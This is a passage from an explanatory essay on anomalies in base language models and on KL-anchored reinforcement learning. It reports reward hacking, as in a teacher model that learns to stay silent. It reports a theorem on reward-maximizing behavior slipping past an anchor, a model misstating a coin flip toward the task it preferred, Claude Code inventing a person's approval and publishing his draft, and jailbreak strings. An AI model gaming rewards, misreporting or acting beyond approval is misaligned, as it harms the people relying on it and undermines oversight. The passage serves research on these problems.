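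They also show when growth is only linear. If the expert could take over after any mistake and limit its total cost to $u$, the imitator's extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. But here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations that the imitator itself reaches. To lower that rate, their method DAgger lets the imitator act, records what the expert would have done in each situation and trains on the combined data. They used it to teach programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play *Super Mario Bros.*

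The equivalent for a base model would be to have people continue large numbers of model-written texts that have started to go wrong. Ordinary pretraining includes nothing like this.

### When log-loss training avoids the problem

The quadratic result counts mistakes, which suits an expert with one correct action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained a better result for imitators trained with log loss. They treat such training as a choice among a set $\Pi$ of possible models, based on how much probability each gives to $n$ complete sequences. If $\Pi$ contains the expert's exact distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen model satisfies

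$$D_H^2(Q,P)\leq\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the distributions over whole sequences. The length of the sequences doesn't appear in the bound. The probability that the model writes any given kind of text, such as incoherent text, differs from the expert's by at most $D_H$. With a million possible models, a million documents and $\delta=0.01$, that is 0.6 percentage points, whether the documents have a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

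This is consistent with the nonsense calculation. A model with 0.1% nonsense per step loses only about 0.001 nats per token to an otherwise identical clean model, but this adds up to about 1 nat over a 1,000-token document. After 20 such documents, the clean model has given the data $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times as much probability. Longer documents make the difference easier to detect. Log loss will therefore strongly favor a clean model if one is available and training can find it.

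The guarantee has limits even then. Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's shortfall can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. When the expert's choices vary, as an author's do, it can in general shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as much data. The size of $\Pi$ is also a problem. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion, and 15 billion documents would not be enough to make the bound useful. The count probably overstates the number of effectively different models, but the theorem alone can't provide a guarantee for real base models.

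Errors can grow with length again if no available model matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) construct such cases in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. In these cases, the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the truth, but log-loss training chooses one whose squared distance is on the order of $\varepsilon^2T$, where $T$ is the text length in tokens. If the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, the chosen model's could be around 0.1 for 1,000-token texts, ignoring constant factors.

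They also proved that every training objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. A different statistical method avoids it but requires an impractical optimization. If a standard conjecture in cryptography is true, no efficient algorithm can remove almost all of the growth, even for a much simpler class of models than neural networks.

No finite network is likely to represent human writing exactly, so the less favorable theory seems to fit base models better. But it describes worst cases and doesn't predict how fast a particular model will drift. Even when a network could represent a language exactly, limited data can keep it from learning to do so. LeBrun and colleagues trained networks on text generated by a network of the same kind, and the trained networks still gave damaged sentences too much probability.

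### The cost of moving away from the base model

Errors in a base model can also matter after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains the model to produce texts that score well on some measure of reward. The measure is usually imperfect, and training may find texts that score well but are bad, which is called reward hacking. A common safeguard is to anchor the new model $\pi$ to the base model $Q$ with a penalty on the divergence between them:

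$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D(\pi\|Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in pretraining. It is large when the new model writes texts that the base model makes very improbable, and it puts little weight on texts the new model stops writing. The penalty therefore discourages inventions, but its size depends on the base model's probabilities instead of on what people write.

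Suppose training restricts the output to a set of texts that the base model gives a total probability of $\delta$, without changing their relative frequencies. Every text in the set becomes $1/\delta$ times as likely, so the divergence is

$$D(\pi\|Q)=\ln\frac1\delta$$

If a model writes only texts from a set that the base model produces one time in a million, its divergence from the base model can be as low as 13.8 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that averages only 0.014 nats per token, so the model looks very close to the base model by this measure.

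Whether such a change pays depends on the reward. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best possible solution multiplies each text's base probability by an exponential function of its reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes the resulting ratio between any two outputs as

$$\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}=\frac{Q(x_1)}{Q(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

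If an odd text is a million times less likely than a normal one under the base model but scores one point higher, then with $\beta=0.1$ it remains about 45 times less likely. With $\beta=0.05$ it becomes 485 times more likely.

Repetition adds especially little by this measure. If a base model immediately repeats a sentence in 0.02% of cases, the same rate as Wikipedia, forcing the first repeat adds 8.5 nats. Once the model is in a stable loop that continues with probability 0.999 per token, another 1,000 tokens of repetition add only 1 nat in total.

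### Why an imitator is a weak anchor

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that anchoring a new model to a base model that predicts people does not, in general, keep the new model close to people. Pretraining keeps the divergence from people to the base model small, and anchoring keeps the divergence from the new model to the base model small, but together they don't ensure a small divergence from the new model to people. For example, suppose both models behave exactly like people, except that 0.5% of the time they do something people never do. The first two divergences are then 0.005 and 0 nats, but the third is infinite.

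That example is mild because the behavior is still rare. Their main theorem concerns behavior that could take over completely. It assumes an idealized predictor that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

The proof uses an event that has never happened before, such as a new kind of request. For every program that predicts human behavior, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts actions that maximize the reward. Past data can't distinguish the two programs because they have made identical predictions so far. The second program is longer by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for good actions. If that takes 100 bits, the predictor gives the reward-maximizing behavior at least about $2^{-100}$ of the weight it gives to human behavior.

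Switching to that behavior after the event therefore adds at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats, to the divergence, no matter how long the behavior continues. The theorem holds even if the people in the data would never act that way. More data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly. If high reward is possible only through harmful actions, a developer would need to tightly limit the total divergence over the model's whole period of operation, not just keep the average per token small.

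Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no real network is a predictor of this kind. The theorem shows that good prediction alone doesn't make it safe to rely on keeping a model close to the base model. It doesn't show that trained networks let such behavior through with only a small penalty.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in a simulated conversation, using the base version of Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. The base model wrote a student's lines, and a model trained by reinforcement learning wrote a teacher's. Another program rated the tone of the student's replies, and the teacher received a higher reward for more positive ratings. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The network's design limited the teacher's divergence from base Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

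With 20 nats, the teacher learned to leave its turns empty. The student then did the same, and the program rated each empty reply as neutral, worth half of the maximum reward. Shorter turns left room for more replies, which increased the total reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns, after which base Mixtral also predicted more empty turns. With 10 nats, the teacher also shifted toward empty turns but could not produce them as reliably.

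In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the base model's conversations over the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of cases and over the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same limits, empty turns were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. This makes sense if a one-time switch uses most of the nats, because a longer conversation has more turns after the switch.

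The experiment clearly shows that behavior can change completely even when the average divergence is small. It is less clear that base Mixtral overestimated how often people are silent. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that so many real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, but they did not count such conversations in the corpus. Text extraction from web pages could also produce such transcripts by dropping the lines and keeping the speaker labels. The alternating empty turns are also a repetition loop, so base Mixtral could give a high probability to continuing them because of the same copying that sustains other loops.

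The setup was also small, with one base model, one flawed reward and seven training runs. The silence was simple to describe, as the theorem requires, but not because it maximized the reward. Cohen and colleagues say they did not test that step of the argument.

### Replies and alternatives

In a thread on the forum LessWrong, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader of the paper objected that anchoring an AI to human behavior stops being useful when the developer wants it to do things people can't. Cohen and colleagues accept a version of this point, since avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit a system's abilities.

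Another argued that if a system can extend its idea of reward to a new situation, it can probably extend its idea of normal behavior too. A third thought the idea of reward extends further than the idea of normal behavior, because someone can recognize that a chess game has been won or malaria cured even if no person would have taken the steps that led there. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it assumes a predictor that keeps every program in consideration, and a trained network may generalize more narrowly.

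A commenter also compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes to a picture make a classifier give the wrong answer. The commenter proposed measuring divergence at several levels, such as token by token and in a summary of the whole conversation. A summary in which the teacher never spoke would look strange even if each empty turn seemed normal given the one before it. Nobody in the thread had tested the idea.

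Cohen and colleagues propose a different anchor, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behavior that remains plausible. If the true model is among them, the anchor never makes an action more likely than it is for people, so a system that stays close to the anchor also stays close to people. The anchor's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the system asks a person for help. There is no practical way yet to compute this anchor for a large network.

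In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues instead steer training toward solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward, because reward measures tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a divergence penalty in several language model experiments. For example, it prevented models from exploiting another model that graded their math answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the theory linking such solutions to accurate rewards assumes, among other things, continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens.

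### What the anchor still prevents

The same mathematics limits how common a rare behavior can become. If the base model shows a behavior in a share $\delta$ of texts and the new model in a larger share $a$, the divergence per text must be at least

$$a\ln\frac a\delta+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-\delta}$$

The table shows the largest share that each limit on the divergence allows.

| Share of base model's texts | 0.1 nats per text | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
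|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 100% |
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% | 74% |

A tight limit on divergence over whole texts is therefore a real safeguard. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* concludes that reward hacking stays rare if it is rare in the base model and the allowed divergence is small. Behavior that is impossible for the base model also remains impossible at any finite divergence, although a softmax gives every token some probability. Cohen and colleagues found that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. Under that limit, even if the base model is a perfect model of people, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward.

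The table also gives the most that a limit permits, and training will not necessarily reach it. Most low-probability texts serve no goal. For example, a biography that turns into web code receives no extra reward, so by the ratio in *GARDO*, it becomes no more common relative to other texts with the same reward. Training favors odd behavior only when that behavior raises the reward.

That behavior also has to turn up during training. If it occurs in one of a million base-model texts, 100,000 samples have about a 10% chance of containing it. Behavior that can develop gradually is easier to find. For example, a single empty turn is much more likely than a silent conversation, and each empty turn can earn some reward. Even so, one of Cohen and colleagues' four runs with a 10-nat limit earned much less reward than the others, and they excluded it as insufficiently trained.

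## Competing readings of the anomalies

People who accept the same measurements of base models still disagree about what kind of system produces the strange output. Some think it is an imitator of people that isn't good enough yet. Others think it is an accurate copy of a corpus that people only partly wrote. A third group thinks it is a process unlike a human mind that produces human-like text among other things.

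### Imitation with limited ability

The most developed version of the limited-ability reading is the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained network to an author who has to work out what each character in a story knows and wants. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier work, including a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. In this "simulator" view, a base model computes how a text is likely to continue, and any goals belong to the characters in the text, not to the model.

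Chat models make some mistakes that no plausible character would make. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues respond with the example of a fictional character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better, but either way the author is portraying a character. The mistake would count against their account only if the author wrote the words for some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message.

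On one reading, most bizarre errors come from what the network doesn't know or can't do. Similarly, nonsense strings that make a chat model comply with harmful requests do so by corrupting the network's portrayal of the assistant, much as getting a novelist drunk would change how a character behaves.

All these examples come from assistants. The part of the argument about ability also applies to base models, because the limits belong to the underlying network. It can be stated more precisely for base models, where imitating people badly means that the learned distribution still diverges from the distribution of human text.

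The part about characters applies less well to base models, which have no fixed role, and many documents have no speaker. In a forum exchange, one participant described GPT-J as an impersonal language machine whose text may contain many voices, one or none. Lopez replied that base models seem to have personas by default and that the impersonal manner comes from training. Whether a persona appears probably depends largely on the prompt, since continuing a diary requires writing as a person, unlike continuing a server log.

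Marks and colleagues also describe cases in which a chat model drops the Assistant role. When a user's message consisted only of the word "prompt" in curly braces, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python program. Braces like these mark a placeholder in code, and a program that calls Anthropic's models could contain the same speaker labels as a real conversation. A base model that replied this way would be continuing a plausible document, so some cases in which an assistant seems to switch documents may be ordinary base-model behavior.

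Limited ability explains glitch tokens well, since the network never learned to process them, and it also explains why small models loop more than large ones when they run out of facts. It explains regurgitation worst, because larger models recite more than smaller ones, and a human author doesn't write out long stretches of someone else's book for lack of skill. Repetition loops also depend partly on nearly perfect recall of earlier text, which people lack.

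### Faithful imitation of a mixed corpus

*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* describes an ideal model as "a microscope into its dataset", which users could query to get answers from the data. It presents this as a goal and calls current practice messy. The corpus reading makes the stronger claim that base models are already close to this ideal, so strange output mostly reflects strange data.

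The corpus reading is the easiest to refute because anyone with a public corpus can check its predictions. If it is right, each anomaly should be about as common in plain samples as in the corpus, become rarer when developers clean the corpus, and appear at similar rates in all models trained on the same text.

The corpus reading explains well why base models switch to a new document after a separator, produce website boilerplate and recite much-copied passages. It even explains why a space at the end of a prompt causes trouble, because the trouble reflects token patterns in the training data.

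It also predicts that models will become less like people as the training corpus becomes less human. *Selection pressures on LM personas* points out that model outputs spread online and return to the training data, sometimes indirectly through blog posts about conversations with models. Outputs that attract attention spread more, which favors some personas over others.

Suppose a quarter of a corpus comes from earlier models, and 2% of those pages contain a repetition loop, compared with 0.2% of human pages. Loops then occur on 0.65% of all pages, so a model that matched the corpus perfectly would loop about three times as often as people do. Reports of anomalies can also enter the corpus. People have been writing about " SolidGoldMagikarp" since 2023, so a newer model that responds oddly to the string may be imitating those reports.

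The original responses to glitch tokens are the hardest to explain as imitation of the corpus, because the model has nothing to imitate when a token never occurs there. This reading also fails for some behaviors that the corpus does cover. Pythia and GPT-Neo get stuck on one token at different rates despite sharing a corpus, and LeBrun and colleagues' networks gave damaged sentences too much probability. The corpus is still a good explanation for many document switches and recitations.

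### A process unlike a human mind

Supporters of the non-human-process reading point out that a language model receives tokens instead of letters, writes a whole program file in one pass without getting tired, and starts each session with no memory of the last. One reader of the persona essay bet that a model trained on an alien civilization's texts would resemble our models more than our models resemble us.

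Another reader asked which behaviors the two models would share and suggested repetition loops, but thought the training data determines most other behavior. Unlike a model trained only on Klingon text, a model trained on human text can predict how people would judge a moral dilemma. These positions are compatible if the network's design produces some behaviors and the text produces others.

Researchers could test this by training the same kind of network on sequences that nobody wrote, such as DNA or weather records, and looking for the same anomalies with the same internal causes. Any they found couldn't be due to human text. It is already fairly clear that the problem with repeated tokens doesn't depend on human text, because Yona and colleagues' proof relies on how attention averages its inputs, not on what the tokens mean. The same problem could therefore arise in a model of DNA.

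Without tests of this kind, the non-human-process reading is hard to falsify. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that AIs are fundamentally alien. They argue that this claim can't be tested. The objection is serious, because if human-like answers count as a mask and odd answers as a glimpse behind it, no output could count against the claim.

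The reading also does little to explain why base models sometimes resemble people closely, as the base version of Llama 3.1 405B does in English style. A non-human process could produce such a match, but the fact that a process is non-human gives no reason to expect one.

A popular picture of the non-human view is the "masked shoggoth", a tentacled monster wearing a friendly human face. Marks and colleagues use the monster to represent a network that has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. As evidence against the strongest form of this view, they note that post-trained models usually write like base models outside a chat and show no coherent goals there. For example, without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats with the metadata of a programming notebook.

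They also report an exception. In one test, a user flips a coin to decide whether to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem (heads) or ask it for a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The text breaks off just before the user states the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the post-trained model favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. The preference in this test therefore came from post-training. A base model may work in a very non-human way without having any preferences.

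Some critics object to what the persona selection model implies about future systems. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about relying on personas to make superintelligent AI safe, doubts that Anthropic or anyone else knows how to build a system that learns and grows as humans do. Lopez accepts much of the model but suspects that post-training does something much weirder than select a persona. Neither objection has much bearing on anomalies already present before post-training.

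Forum users have also had two copies of a chat model talk to each other without a task. The conversations often settle into one theme or word-for-word repetition, which the experimenters call attractor states. One proposed explanation is that the models revert to base-model behavior as the conversation becomes less like anything in their post-training.

A commenter measured the repetition by how much a compression program could shrink the transcripts. Those from Arcee's Trinity Large shrank 57-fold, and those from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 about 11-fold. The more heavily post-trained models repeated themselves less, as would be expected if the repetition were left over from the base model. But in a small Olmo 3 model, the compression ratio rose from 22 to 46 during fine-tuning, when a leftover behavior should fade. These numbers are noisy, since runs with a single version of a larger Olmo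 model ranged from 17 to 54. There is also no human comparison, and two people forced to talk forever with nothing to do might also behave strangely.

### Can "limited ability" explain anything at all?

Marks and colleagues accept that behavior extremely unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their model. But no such behavior will ever count against it if every instance can be attributed to poor execution.

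An example of self-contradiction from Marks and colleagues shows why "limited ability" may be too broad an explanation. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its written reasoning that this was correct, then answered that it was incorrect, and finally corrected itself and apologized. The model could therefore do the arithmetic. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one that says no to simple math questions and one that knows the answers. That may be right, but "limited ability" then includes a failure to reconcile two roles, and it is hard to think of an error the term would exclude.

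When someone rewords a famous riddle so that the standard answer no longer applies, chat models often give that answer anyway, sometimes even after noting the change. Here too, an alternative explanation is that the model has learned the original riddle so well that the memorized answer overrides reasoning it is capable of.

One critic of the essay thought its other evidence was just as flexible. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code may also start to say it wants to harm people. Under the persona selection model, this happens because someone who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. But the critic argued that if the model had stayed harmless, the essay could have explained that too, by saying that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that the training examples look deliberate, not careless.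 The critic's main request, for surprising predictions made in advance, still seems reasonable.

The best defense of the limited-ability reading is that it makes a testable prediction. If the anomalies come from limited ability, they should shrink as models improve, but results are mixed.

| Behavior | What happens in larger or newer models | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loops | Less common in larger models, with slower gains at large sizes | Mostly |
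| Drift into incoherence | Shrinks very slowly with size on prose | Weakly |
| Glitch tokens | Still present in models from 2026 | Only if the tokenizer is to blame |
| Prompt sensitivity to format | Studies disagree | Unclear |
| Errors when a prompt ends inside a token | Larger models did no better | No |
| Regurgitation | More common in larger models | No |

Glitch tokens and broken token boundaries come from the tokenizer, so a better network can't be expected to fix them. Someone who attributes the anomalies to the network's limited ability could make this point in reply, but they would then be attributing these two to the form of its input instead.

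The limited-ability reading explains nothing in particular when it is applied to every oddity at once, but it can be refuted if it is tested on one behavior at a time. A stricter test is to name the missing ability in advance, supply it, and see whether the failure disappears. The reading holds up fairly well for glitch tokens, because most of the failures disappear when the same string is spelled with shorter tokens. It has already been refuted for regurgitation, where there is no missing ability to supply.

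### Whether failures without a goal matter for safety

None of the five behaviors requires a goal. Many fears about advanced AI concern a capable system pursuing an aim its developers never intended, so it is debatable whether loops and glitch tokens are relevant to those fears.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer evidence that goalless failures may be the more likely kind. They divide a model's error into two parts:

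$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has an average squared error of 9, all of it variance. Consistently pursuing a wrong goal should show up as bias, and erratic behavior as variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

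They tested post-trained reasoning models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Where the models reasoned longer or took more actions, more of the error came from variance. They also split the answers to each science question into those with longer and shorter reasoning. The longer ones were clearly more erratic, although accuracy was similar.

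Model size had less consistent effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. The share of errors due to variance fell with size on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy.

In an experiment closer to pretraining, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, by next-token prediction alone, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They also argue that a language model before reinforcement learning isn't an optimizer at all, and that making it act like one takes considerable effort.

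These results are less reassuring than they may seem, because variance can make up a larger share of a model's error without its behavior becoming more erratic. If the error falls from 1.0 to 0.4 while the share due to variance rises from 40% to 60%, the variance falls from 0.40 to 0.24.

Erratic errors are also easier to remove than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers divides variance by the number of answers but leaves bias unchanged. If the error is half bias and half variance, then after averaging ten answers, variance makes up about 9% of the remaining error and bias the rest. Averaging works for test questions but often not for actions in the world, which may be impossible to undo.

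The tasks also had clear, correct targets, so the results provide little evidence about the case that worries people most, in which developers train a model toward a badly chosen objective. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias from such an objective could come to dominate as models become more capable.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a different reason for separating strangeness from danger. It accepts that alien motives would be a serious problem in a system that optimizes extremely hard for long-term outcomes, but notes that human-like motives with small flaws would be too. It argues that developers don't need to build such systems, so an AI can be somewhat alien and still be safe. On this view, an odd response to a rare token shows that the model behaves unpredictably on some inputs, but not that it wants something harmful.

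The strongest case for taking goalless anomalies seriously is that they can cause harm whether or not the model has motives. Claude Code invented Dwyer's approval and then published his draft, and the result was the same as if it had meant to. People with bad intentions can also exploit these flaws, as they do when they use nonsense strings to get harmful answers.

Bizarre and harmful behavior may also share a cause. *The Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant role. Movement away from that direction predicts harmful or bizarre behavior. Marks and colleagues add that the same direction exists in the base versions of these models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. A monitor for one kind of failure might therefore detect some cases of the other, though the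 finding doesn't show that strange outputs come from hidden goals.

Later training can also give a use to an anomaly that had none, as when Cohen and colleagues' teacher learned to stay silent. That purpose came from the reward, not from the base model. Developers therefore can't use a list of a base model's oddities to predict what a later system will pursue, but they can use it to decide which strange behaviors to watch for when they start rewarding results.
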